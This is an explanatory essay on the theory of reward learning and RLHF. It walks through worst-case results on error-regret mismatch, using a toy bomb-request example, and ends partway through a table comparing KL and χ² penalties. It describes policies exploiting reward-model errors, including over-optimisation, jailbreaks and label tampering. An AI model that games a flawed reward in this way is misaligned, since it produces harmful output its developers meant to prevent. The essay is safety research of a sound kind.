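# Treating reward learning as a black box in safety analysis

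## How a reward is learned and optimised, and what can be assumed about the learner

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers collect human judgements of a system's behaviour, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and then train the system to score highly on that model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

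Developers first fit a reward model, R̂, to data about what people value. R̂ stands in for the true reward, R, which scores outcomes by how much the people concerned value them and which nobody can inspect directly. Developers then train a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or answers, to score as highly as possible on R̂. This second step does not use R, so any errors in R̂ become part of the training target.

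In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described the split as learning the "What?" separately from the "How?". They favoured it partly because a developer could assess whether the reward model captures the user's intentions without also judging the policy. In their proposal the two steps ran concurrently, with the user giving feedback while the policy changed. The classic recipe for language models is to collect the judgements first, fit R̂, and then train the policy, though large developers now repeat these steps over several rounds.

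### States, actions, return and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Lambert introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the current temperature of the room. The actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is "on below 70, off otherwise"; more generally, a policy gives each action a probability in each state. The return of a policy π is the total reward it can expect over time:

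J(π) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

To say how bad a policy is, one needs a scale. Lukas Fluri and five co-authors, who in 2025 summarised their analysis of reward learning on the web forum LessWrong, use normalised regret:

Reg(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

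J_max and J_min are the returns of the best and worst possible policies, with all returns measured under the true reward R. If the best thermostat rule earns 10 and the worst earns 0, a rule that earns 7 has a regret of 0.3. Computing regret requires R, so it is a theoretical quantity that nobody can compute for a real chatbot.

Language models allow a simpler version. In standard RLHF, the state is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, because the answer does not determine which prompt comes next. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit. It needs no discounting, and the return is the average true reward of the answers.

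Most of what follows uses a small example adapted from Fluri and colleagues. The only prompt is a request for bomb-making instructions. One answer, a refusal, is good and has true reward 1. The other 1,000 answers are harmful and have true reward 0. They differ from one another only in style, such as being written in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. A policy that refuses with probability p has return p and regret 1 − p.

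### Learning from comparisons

Labellers in RLHF usually pick the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of writing down a reward. In the standard set-up, both answers come from the reference policy, which is the model before reward-based training, so labellers rarely see answers that this model rarely gives.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

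P(a₁ preferred to a₂, given s) = exp R(s, a₁) / (exp R(s, a₁) + exp R(s, a₂))

Dividing through by the numerator shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, the labeller picks each answer half the time. When they differ by 1, the labeller picks the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, this rises to 95%.

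*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a model in which the labeller perceives each answer's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). Long before chatbots, researchers first used models of this kind to describe how people tell sensations apart and how they choose between ways of travelling through a city.

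Fitting R̂ then means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(R̂(s, preferred answer) − R̂(s, rejected answer)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If R̂ scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts R̂ to bring the average down. In practice R̂ is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

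### Where developers still use learned rewards

Some reward-based training of language models no longer uses a learned reward. Where a program can check an answer, developers increasingly drop the reward model and reward the answer for passing the check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the standard checks are matching the final answer in mathematics and running the code in programming. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method the dominant paradigm for training large reasoning models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model Mellum 2 was trained without a reward model because every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, and noise from a learned reward could have swamped the training signal. Open-ended helpfulness mostly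 allows no such check, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) considers learned rewards worth using there despite their drawbacks. Lambert says RLHF is now used mainly to shape style and other subtle preferences. A single model can need both kinds of reward. DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 reasoning model with checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Scoring whether a chatbot should have refused a request usually calls for a learned reward, because it requires a judgement about harm.

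### Why low average error may not be enough

For ordinary prediction, low average error is the right goal. If a photograph classifier has enough training examples, and the training and test examples are independent draws from the same fixed distribution, low training error makes low test error likely. The classifier may still fail badly on some unusual kind of photograph, but that kind is as rare in testing as in training, so the failure matters little.

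Reward learning breaks the second condition. The data distribution, D, gives the frequency of each prompt and answer in the reward model's training data. In the bomb example, suppose refusals make up 99% of D and the 1,000 harmful styles share the remaining 1% equally, so each has a frequency of one in 100,000. Suppose also that R̂ agrees with R on every answer except the cat-emoji one, which it scores at 2 instead of 0. Its average error on D is then 2 × 0.00001, or 0.00002, so it predicts the reward of new answers from D very accurately.

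R̂ fails as a training target. Its highest score is 2, which it gives to the cat-emoji instructions, so the policy that is optimal under R̂ produces them every time. That policy's regret is 1, the worst possible. The average error of R̂ on the policy's answers is 2, which is 100,000 times its average error on D. R̂ is the same in both measurements, but training the policy changed the answers over which the error is averaged.

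Researchers call this change in frequencies a distribution shift. Fluri and colleagues use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low error on its training distribution but its optimal policy has high regret. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A developer who suspected overfitting would test R̂ on fresh comparisons drawn from D, and in the example R̂ would almost certainly pass. Lambert makes much the same distinction between overfitting and what practitioners call over-optimisation, in which the policy's scores from the reward model improve but stop reflecting what people want. His examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repetitions of a rare word that happens to raise the score.

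Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for differing from the reference policy and so limits how much probability can move to rare answers. How well this works depends on the strength of the penalty and the size of the errors in R̂.

### Does it matter how likely the bad reward model is?

The cat-emoji example shows that a harmful R̂ can have low error, but not that any real learner would return that R̂, because the error was added by hand.

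Suppose instead that a developer draws 20,000 answers to the bomb prompt from D, enough for 10,000 comparisons. About 820 of the 1,000 harmful styles will not appear among them. The comparisons don't determine the scores of those styles, so the scores R̂ gives them depend on the learner's architecture, initial weights and training procedure. A learner's tendency to return some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. Since developers build R̂ out of a language model already trained on a great deal of text, it may well score bomb instructions in Welsh much as it scores them in English. In that case, the 180 or so styles that did appear are enough for it to learn how to score the rest. If the learner instead scored the missing styles haphazardly, overrating just one of the 820 could be enough for optimisation to lead to harmful answers.

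A safety analysis can try to estimate how likely the learner is to return a harmful R̂, which requires assumptions about how the learner behaves. Or it can examine only whether a harmful R̂ is possible given low error. The second approach needs no theory of deep learning and applies to every learner, including those nobody has built yet, but it does not estimate how often training will produce a harmful R̂.

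Part of the difficulty in judging this choice is that "the learner recovers the reward" can mean several things.

**Exact recovery** is the claim that R̂ equals R. Even unlimited comparisons cannot establish it, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function that makes the data most probable is in general not unique, unless the reward of some reference answer is fixed beforehand. This ambiguity does not in itself harm the policy, because adding 5 to every score changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the regret.

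**Adequate recovery** is the claim that R̂ is close enough to R for a policy trained on R̂ to have low regret, which is what developers need. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed in their research programme that user intentions can be learned "to a sufficiently high accuracy", given enough model capacity and the right training algorithm. They acknowledged that machine learning performs poorly outside its training distribution, which they considered relevant to the assumption but not in contradiction with it. The average error on D is a poor guide to whether R̂ is accurate enough. In the example, an R̂ that misses by 0.4 on all 1,001 answers has an average error 20,000 times that of the cat-emoji R̂. Yet it always scores the refusal above every harmful answer (at least 0.6 against at most 0.4), so its optimal policy has no regret.

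**A particular harmful error** is the claim that R̂ is some specific bad function, such as the one that scores the cat-emoji answer at 2. Any one such function may be very improbable, but it can still be likely that R̂ is one of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 harmful styles had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of outscoring the refusal. The chance that at least one did would be about 63%, and one is enough to make the optimal policy harmful. An argument from likelihoods therefore has to add them up over all the harmful functions, which requires knowing how the learner's errors are correlated across answers.

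Fluri and colleagues do not consider these likelihoods. They define a data distribution as unsafe if at least one R̂ with low error on it has an optimal policy with high regret, even if no learner would return that R̂. They treat both fitting the reward and training the policy as black boxes, which they believe is "the only assumption that we can tractably make". On that basis they prove that many realistic data distributions are unsafe. They acknowledge that deep learning does better than the worst case in many settings, and they leave open to what extent the failures they analyse explain the errors seen in practice.

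## No assumption about the learner: the worst-case analysis of Fluri and co-authors

Fluri and colleagues class a data distribution as safe or unsafe based on the true reward, the environment and two thresholds. The first threshold, ε, is the largest average error a developer will accept in R̂. The second, L, is the level at which regret becomes unacceptable.

### What makes a data distribution safe

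Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution D safe if, for every reward model R̂ and every policy π̂, the first two of these properties together guarantee the third:

1. R̂ has low error on D: the average of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range R over D is at most ε. Here range R is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward.
2. π̂ is optimal for R̂: no other policy has a higher return when R̂ supplies the rewards. If training includes a penalty, such as the KL penalty, π̂ maximises the return minus the penalty.
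3. π̂ has low regret: Reg(π̂) is less than L under the true reward R.

D is unsafe if even one pair of R̂ and π̂ has the first two properties and lacks the third.

We can apply this to the bomb example by making the harmful answers rarer. The true rewards stay the same, so the range R is 1. Each harmful style now has a probability of one in a million under D, which leaves 99.9% for the refusal. We set ε to 0.01 and L to 0.5, so a policy is acceptable if it refuses more than half the time, which is a very lenient standard for bomb-making instructions.

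The R̂ that overrates only the cat-emoji answer, scoring it at 2, now has an average error of 0.000002, 5,000 times smaller than the limit. Its optimal policy still has a regret of 1, so D is unsafe.

An error limit of 0.01 would allow much worse reward models than this one. R̂ could score the cat-emoji answer at 10,000 and stay within the limit. It could also score all 1,000 harmful styles at 2, which ranks them all above the refusal, with an average error of only 0.002. The average stays this low because 99.9% of the data are refusals, which this R̂ scores correctly. A limit of 0.0005 would rule out any R̂ that ranks all the harmful styles above the refusal, but not the one that overrates only the cat-emoji answer.

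Property 1 compares R̂'s scores with the true scores, whereas RLHF fits R̂ to choices between answers. Fluri and colleagues show that low error in the sense of Property 1 also keeps many common training losses low. Their negative results therefore carry over, because the harmful R̂ would also have a low loss on those measures. Their positive results carry over less easily. If R̂ adds 5 to every true reward, it predicts comparisons perfectly, yet its error in the example is 5.

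### A small enough error always suffices

The first results are encouraging. Theorem 3.1 shows that if D gives every state–action pair some probability, however small, then for any L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe. Every pair contributes to the average error, so as ε shrinks towards zero, R̂ has to approach R everywhere, and eventually no policy that is optimal for R̂ can have high regret. This argument fails if D gives a harmful answer no probability, because R̂ can then give that answer any score without adding to its error.

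Proposition 3.2 says how small is small enough. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

where range J is J_max − J_min and min D is the probability of the rarest state–action pair.

The min D term causes the problem. A limit on the average error allows all of R̂'s error to fall on a single pair. If that pair has probability D(s, a), the error there can be as large as ε / D(s, a), as a fraction of range R. This is how the cat-emoji score could reach 10,000 in the example. The factor 1 − γ matters in longer tasks, where errors in the reward can add up over many steps.

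In the bomb example there is only one step, so γ can be 0. Both ranges are 1, min D is one in a million and L is 0.5, which gives a limit on ε of about 0.00000035. The example is simple enough to find the exact limit by hand. The smallest error that makes R̂ fail is raising one harmful style from 0 to 1. That style then ties with the refusal, so always writing it is one of the optimal policies. This change gives an average error of 0.000001, so D is safe for every ε below one in a million. The formula is too strict here by a factor of just under three. Fluri and colleagues show that in general it is tight up to a factor of √2.

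Getting the error that low could take millions of answers to a single prompt. With random draws from D, a developer would need about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the cat-emoji style even once, and about 10 million to have the same chance of seeing all 1,000 styles.

The problem is far worse for real language models. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and every answer is 100 tokens long. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No test set could confirm that the error is below that. Fluri and colleagues say more cautiously that training until the error is low enough "might take an infeasibly long amount of time".

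### With a fixed error limit, many distributions are unsafe

In practice a developer would choose an acceptable error ε and then collect data. Proposition 3.3 gives a condition under which this fails. D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D assigns a total probability of less than ε to the state–action pairs that policy reaches.

The proof constructs a harmful R̂ that equals R except on what the bad policy does, which gets high scores. Scores equal to the highest true reward are enough. No single error is then larger than range R, and D gives little probability to what the bad policy does, so the average error is below ε. The bad policy gets the highest available score at every step, so no policy does better under R̂. In the bomb example, the bad policy always writes the cat-emoji answer, which has a probability of one in a million under D, far below 0.01.

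The condition applies to everything the bad policy does, which matters for a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A policy might answer ordinary questions well and write cat-emoji instructions only when someone asks about bombs. Most of what it does is common in the data, so Proposition 3.3 does not apply to it. Regret is also averaged over prompts, so if one prompt in 1,000 is about bombs and true rewards run from 0 to 1 on every prompt, this policy's regret is only about 0.001. D may still be unsafe under the definition, but only if L is very small or the true reward of harmful answers is very negative. The single-prompt example avoids this complication.

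Better data collection cannot always solve the problem. Under Corollary 3.4, every possible D is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies, each with regret of at least L, no two of which ever reach the same state–action pair. Because the probabilities in D add up to 1, at least one of these policies must get a share of no more than ε, so R̂ can overrate it while adding little to the expected error on D. With ε at 0.01, 100 such policies are enough, and the bomb example has 1,000, one for each harmful style. Even a developer who collected equal numbers of every harmful style could give each at most 0.1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues argue that these conditions are "not that uncommon", since a harmful answer can come in so many styles.

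Theorem 3.5 gives the exact boundary between safe and unsafe distributions for training without a penalty. For any environment, true reward and L, there is a matrix M such that D, written as a list of probabilities, is safe if and only if every entry of M · D exceeds ε · range R. Each row of M thus sets a lower bound on a weighted sum of the probabilities. These conditions are linear, so any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe.

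In the bomb example, M is the identity matrix, so D is safe exactly when each of the 1,001 answers has a probability above ε. The refusal is one of these answers because R̂ could also go wrong by scoring it at 0, the same as the harmful answers. At ε = 0.01, the probabilities would have to add up to more than 10, so no D is safe, in agreement with Corollary 3.4. At ε = 0.0005, a developer could make D safe by sampling all the answers equally often. The choice of data therefore matters when the error limit is strict enough.

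Fluri and colleagues also prove versions of these results for training with a penalty (Theorems 4.1 and 4.2) and for RLHF specifically (Theorem 6.1).

### The case for assuming nothing

Fluri and colleagues don't explain why they consider the black-box assumption the only tractable one, but one can make a decent case for that view from their other remarks and related work.

One argument for assuming nothing about the learner is that the results then cover every learner. Computer scientists have long valued worst-case analysis for this kind of generality. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, points out that with a good worst-case guarantee, users don't have to work out which inputs matter in their application. He adds that worst-case analysis is often easier than the alternatives.

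The main alternative is average-case analysis, which needs a probability distribution over the possible cases. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes this method for algorithms, where the analyst specifies how likely each input is and then studies the typical one. For reward learning, the analyst would have to specify how likely each R̂ is, given the data, the architecture and the training procedure. That would amount to a theory of what deep networks learn, and no such theory is generally accepted. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that the field lacks a "concise, predictive theory" linking the individual updates of training to large-scale behaviour. It also says that most current explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs are after-the-fact stories. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) write in *STARC*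 that the theoretical foundations of reward learning "are not yet well-developed".

An analyst could guess a distribution, but a wrong guess might be worse than none. In *Distributional Analysis* (2020), Roughgarden warns that average-case analysis can encourage people to "overfit" a solution to one assumption about the inputs. A safety argument built on a mistaken theory of the learner could be overfitted in the same way and give false reassurance.

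The last argument for worst-case analysis is that if a single failure could be catastrophic, knowing that a learner usually does well may not be enough. Joar Skalse, who conceived and supervised Fluri's project, sets out his wider programme in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. He wants explicit, quantitative safety guarantees, and he doesn't think purely empirical methods can provide adequate assurance for very powerful systems. He also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes using a model of the world to verify mathematically that an AI system meets a safety specification.

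### What "tractable" could mean

Whether the black-box assumption is the *only* tractable one depends on what the word means.

The claim is too strong if a tractable assumption is one from which researchers can prove theorems, because they often prove theorems about specific learners. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees numerical ratings of several answers to each prompt and fits the differences between those ratings. They assume that the true reward equals one of a finite list of candidate functions, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They prove that, with high probability, the learned scores are close on average to the true ones once each prompt's mean score is subtracted. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of prompts and grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. A standard coverage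 argument then gives a bound on regret. Their assumptions may not fit a large neural network well, but they are tractable in this sense.

Even Skalse's agenda allows for this kind of work. One of its open questions is whether PAC-like ("probably approximately correct") bounds could be derived for reward learning. Such a bound gives the probability that a learner's error will be small after it receives a given amount of random data. Under the agenda, guarantees should also rest on "explicit, auditable assumptions". An assumption about the learner could qualify if somebody found a way to audit it.

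The claim is much stronger if "tractable" means general. Any extra assumption about the learner excludes some learners, and nobody can yet say with confidence which assumptions hold for a language model fine-tuned into a reward model. But generality has a drawback, which came up in the comments on a forum post about worst-case thinking. One commenter wrote that worst-case assumptions are often radically easier to reason about than realistic ones. Another replied that in machine learning they usually make the problem impossible, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, no learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A learner therefore needs some inductive bias to predict unseen cases, and an analysis that ignores this bias will find few guarantees. A third commenter thought low regret was still a sensible goal in the worst case, even though accurate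 prediction was not.

"Tractable" could also mean that developers can check the assumption, and the conditions that go with it, for a real system. The black-box approach leaves nothing to check about the learner, but the other conditions are much harder to check. To use Proposition 3.2, a developer would need to know the probability of the rarest possible answer and the average error relative to R, which nobody can observe directly. Theorem 3.5 is even harder to apply, because the entries of M depend on the true reward, on how actions change the state, and on which policies have regret of at least L. Fluri and colleagues give an algorithm for computing M, but they say that doing so is infeasible in most realistic settings and restrict it to theory and toy examples. A developer who knew R well enough to compute M would also have little need to learn a reward.

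The negative results are easier to apply. Proposition 3.3 requires only that some bad policy gives answers that are rare in the data. This is plausible, even without measurement, for a chatbot with an enormous range of possible answers.

### Nothing needs to select the harmful reward model

Worst-case analysis normally takes the algorithm as given and looks for the input on which it performs worst. Fluri and colleagues instead fix the true reward and the data distribution and look for the worst R̂ that a learner might return. Lee and colleagues specify the learner, and their bound must hold for any true reward that meets their assumptions, with high probability over the random data. A bad result in the usual analysis shows that a particular algorithm fails on a particular input, whereas a bad result in Fluri and colleagues' analysis shows only that low average error does not rule out failure.

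Even the usual kind of worst-case analysis can mislead. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method, an algorithm from the 1940s for linear programming (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints). In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial problems on which the method takes exponentially long. In practice it routinely solves problems with millions of variables, and people still use variants of it. Roughgarden concludes that worst-case analysis predicts performance accurately only when performance varies little from one input to another. In the bomb example, performance varies as much as possible, since the optimal policies of the reward models that meet the error limit have regrets ranging from 0 to 1.

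Another of his examples, deciding which stored page to discard when a computer's small, fast memory is full, is an even closer parallel. Discarding the page that has gone unused for longest works well in practice, because programs tend to return to pages they used recently. But every deterministic rule has some sequence of requests on which it fails every time, so pure worst-case analysis cannot show that one rule is better than another. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues' classification gives the same result for a learner that generalises well across languages and styles as for one that scores unfamiliar styles at random, if both use the same D.

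The worst case does fit policy training, because it is reasonable to assume that a strong optimiser will find any answer that R̂ overrates. Property 2 makes the extreme version of this assumption by requiring a perfectly optimal policy. A real policy that initially writes the cat-emoji answer once in a million attempts might never produce it during training, and so never receive the inflated score.

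The learner that fits R̂, by contrast, searches for a function that predicts people's judgements, and nothing in that search rewards it for overrating the cat-emoji answer. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, draws this distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He argues that if something is optimising against you, you should assume it will find whatever gap you have left. But ordinary training doesn't optimise for dangerous models, so if some could pass through it undetected, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". He is writing about training powerful AI systems in general, but his argument also applies to reward models. The exception would be an attacker who tampered with the labels to plant an error, a scenario he considers unlikely.

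The argument from high stakes now looks weaker. AISI says that safety arguments based on average behaviour do not give high assurance "if an attacker can force the model into rare, but unsafe states". That is a good reason to consider the worst prompt an attacker could send to a trained system, but not to assume the worst R̂, because an attacker outside the company does not choose R̂. Fluri and colleagues' definition also does not cover the worst prompt, since regret averages over prompts.

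"Unsafe" therefore means that low average error does not guarantee safety. The label applies whether the chance of a harmful R̂ is one in a billion or nearly certain. Another kind of guarantee may still be possible, such as one based on a fact about the learner or on direct tests of how R̂ scores rare answers.

The definition's pessimism also makes a result that D is safe more valuable, because it holds even for the most unfortunate learner, but makes a result that D is unsafe less informative. Nearly all the results that apply to realistic systems show that D is unsafe. They are still useful for ruling out a bad argument, since they show that a developer needs more support than a 1% error in the reward model to claim that a chatbot is safe. Shlegeris makes a similar point about cryptographers, who assume that someone is always listening. They either find a method that works even then or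 learn that they need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

Fluri and colleagues describe their results as "weak evidence" that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They concede that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that the biases of particular algorithms might avoid the most pathological mismatches. They consider studying these biases the most promising direction for future work, although standard RLHF does not appear to escape the problem. They also offer their results as a potential explanation for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse, but this claim is less well supported. The theorems show that a reward model with low error could cause such behaviour, but showing that it does would require finding the errors in actual reward models and tracing the behaviour back to them.

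An analysis can also assume something about the learner without having a full theory of it. For the memory problem, researchers measure how strongly requests cluster on recent pages and prove worst-case results for a given degree of clustering. A similar approach is possible in the bomb example. Suppose the learner treats harmful styles somewhat alike, so that its scores for any two of them never differ by more than 0.5. To raise the cat-emoji answer to 1, level with the refusal, R̂ would have to score the other 999 styles at 0.5 or more. The average error would be at least 0.0005, compared with 0.000001 before. D would be safe for any ε below 0.0005, which is about 500 times looser than the limit in the black-box analysis. D would still be unsafe at ε = 0.01, and the developer would need evidence that the learner does treat the styles alike.

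## A known training objective: RLHF with a KL penalty

One objection to Fluri and colleagues' general results is that the biases of a particular training algorithm might rule out the worst reward models. To answer it, they specify RLHF in its simplest standard form, with one round of labelling followed by one round of policy training.

Because both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy, πref, an answer is exactly as common in the data as it is in πref's output. The error limit ε now applies to the Bradley–Terry comparison loss, so R̂ has to predict the labellers' choices well on average, and its scores no longer need to be close to the true ones. Finally, the policy maximises a penalised objective:

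expected R̂(s, a) − λ · KL(π ‖ πref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|s) / πref(a|s)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability to answers that πref rarely gives. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and also keeps its answers varied. The cat-emoji failure could not happen if the penalty always kept the policy where the reward model is accurate.

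### The policy that the penalty produces

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(a) · [R̂(a) − λ log(π(a) / πref(a))]

R̂(a) equals λ log exp(R̂(a)/λ), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−λ Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / (πref(a) · exp(R̂(a)/λ))]

The products πref(a) · exp(R̂(a)/λ) add up to some number Z, which is usually not 1. Dividing each by Z turns them into a probability distribution, π*:

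π*(a) = πref(a) · exp(R̂(a)/λ) / Z

The objective equals λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive π* this way. Dymetman (2026) gives a shorter proof in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

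The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds:

π*(a) / π*(b) = πref(a) / πref(b) · exp((R̂(a) − R̂(b)) / λ)

Every lead of 2.3λ in score multiplies an answer's odds by ten. Adding the same constant to every score still changes nothing.

### How large an error has to be

Take the version of the bomb example in which πref refuses 99.9% of the time and writes each harmful style once in a million answers. Suppose R̂ is right about everything except the cat-emoji answer. For that answer to take half the output, its lead over the refusal must cancel reference odds of 999,000 to 1 against it:

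lead = λ · ln(999,000) ≈ 13.8λ

At λ = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the lead has to be about 1.38, so R̂ would have to score the cat-emoji answer at 2.38, compared with 1 for the refusal. At λ = 1, the lead has to be about 13.8.

The KL penalty helps. Without it, an R̂ that scored the cat-emoji answer at 2 produced a policy that wrote nothing else. At λ = 0.1, the same R̂ produces a policy that writes it 2.2% of the time. That is still far too often for bomb-making instructions, and more than 20,000 times the reference rate for that style. The protection also weakens quickly as the score rises, with the harmful share reaching 77% at 2.5 and 99.8% at 3. If R̂ overrates all 1,000 styles equally, a lead of only 0.69 is enough for them to make up half the output, because their combined reference rate is one in a thousand.

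### Why the comparison loss barely notices

Only one comparison in 500,000 includes the cat-emoji answer, and in nearly all of those the other answer is a refusal. The true rewards differ by 1, so labellers prefer the refusal 73% of the time. Under the R̂ that scores the cat-emoji answer at 2.38, the predicted rate is 20%. The expected loss on such a comparison is 1.23 for this R̂ and 0.58 for the true reward, which raises the average loss over all comparisons by about 0.0000013. At λ = 1, where the score has to be 14.8, the loss on the affected comparisons is about 10, but the average loss is still only 0.000019 higher than under the true reward.

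These averages are so small partly because 99.8% of the pairs are two identical refusals, which carry no information. A developer who discarded them would see increases of 0.00065 and 0.0095. Both are small compared with 0.58, the loss that even a perfect reward model would have because labellers' choices are noisy.

The same holds for any rare answer. If πref gives an answer with a small probability p, the lead required grows in proportion to λ ln(1/p). The loss on each affected comparison grows roughly in proportion to that lead, and about 2p of comparisons are affected. Their total contribution to the loss is therefore roughly proportional to p ln(1/p), which goes to zero as p does. Making an answer ten times rarer adds only 2.3λ to the required lead, but it also makes the comparisons that could expose the error ten times rarer.

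With 10,000 comparisons on this prompt, the developer has only a 2% chance of seeing the cat-emoji answer at all.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 4.1, the encouraging result, applies to any continuous penalty that is smallest at πref, including the KL penalty. It assumes that D gives every state–action pair nonzero probability, and that πref is not already the best policy under the true reward minus the penalty. Under these assumptions, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than πref. The regret threshold L is therefore πref's own regret, whereas in the earlier results the developer could choose it.

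To see why, suppose that R̂ equals R. The trained policy then beats πref on reward minus penalty. Its penalty is at least as large as πref's, so its true return must be higher than πref's. As in Theorem 3.1, if ε is small enough, the same conclusion holds for every R̂ within the limit.

In the bomb example, πref has a regret of 0.001. If error is measured as the average difference between R̂ and R, the guarantee at λ = 0.1 holds for ε up to about 0.0000017. A developer who accepted a regret of 0.5 could allow an ε of 0.0000024 at λ = 0.1, or 0.000015 at λ = 1. The limit without a penalty was 0.000001, so the penalty loosens it by a factor of 2.4 or 15. Even the looser of these two limits is hundreds of times stricter than an error limit of 0.01.

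Theorem 4.2, the negative counterpart, starts from a deterministic policy with the worst possible regret, 1. It shows that D is unsafe for any L below 1 if D assigns a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) to the state–action pairs this policy reaches. C is a finite constant that depends on the environment, the bad policy, L, λ and the penalty. The proof builds R̂ as in Proposition 3.3, but C appears because the inflated scores must now also outweigh the penalty. For the cat-emoji policy at L = 0.5, a direct calculation gives a condition of the same form, with 1.38 in place of C at λ = 0.1 and 13.8 at λ = 1. With ε = 0.01, the condition holds if the policy's answers have a probability in D of at most about 0.4% at λ = 0.1 or 0.07% at λ = 1. Their probability is one in a million, so it holds in both cases.

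Theorem 6.1 deals with RLHF itself, including the comparison loss. It requires πref to give every answer some probability. Every prompt must also have at least one answer that is both bad and rare:

- Its true reward is below (1 − L) · (best reward for that prompt) + L · (worst reward for that prompt).
- πref gives it a sufficiently low probability, where what counts as low depends on how much error the developer permits.

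Data from πref are then unsafe for RLHF, whatever mix of prompts the developer uses. In the bomb example with L = 0.5, the reward threshold is 0.5, and every harmful style falls below it with a score of 0.

The proof works by picking one such answer for each prompt and raising its score until the exponential formula gives it most of the output. A policy whose answers were all exactly at the reward threshold would have a regret of L. The chosen answers are below the threshold, so the penalised policy can still give a few good answers and have a regret of at least L. The comparison loss stays within its limit because the chosen answers are rare.

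Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. That seems right to me about πref, but the R̂ in the proof is very odd, because it overrates a bad answer to every prompt and its scores have no limit. An answer with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ needs a score lead of about 108 at λ = 0.1, and about 1,080 at λ = 1.

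A developer can rule out scores like that by clipping. Suppose clipping keeps the scores of any two answers to the bomb prompt within 5 points of each other. At λ = 1, training can then multiply the odds of harmful answers by at most e⁵, or about 148, which keeps their total share below 13% whatever R̂ the learner returns. At λ = 0.1, the limit rises to e⁵⁰, so the same clipping gives no protection.

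### A penalty that rises faster

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to the exponential. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R_max/λ). The paper adds a second penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the squared change in each answer's probability relative to πref. With both penalties, the factor is at most about 1 + R_max/λ.

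The difference is very large in the bomb example. The second column below gives the lead at which the cat-emoji answer makes up half the output. The last column shows the drawback of each penalty when R̂ is correct, giving the refusal rate after training from a worse reference policy that refuses only 5% of the time.

| Penalty | Lead needed for half the output | Refusals after training, starting from 5% |
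|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.38 | 99.9% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 13.8 | 12.5% |
| KL and χ², both weighted 0.1 | about 50,000 | 40% |

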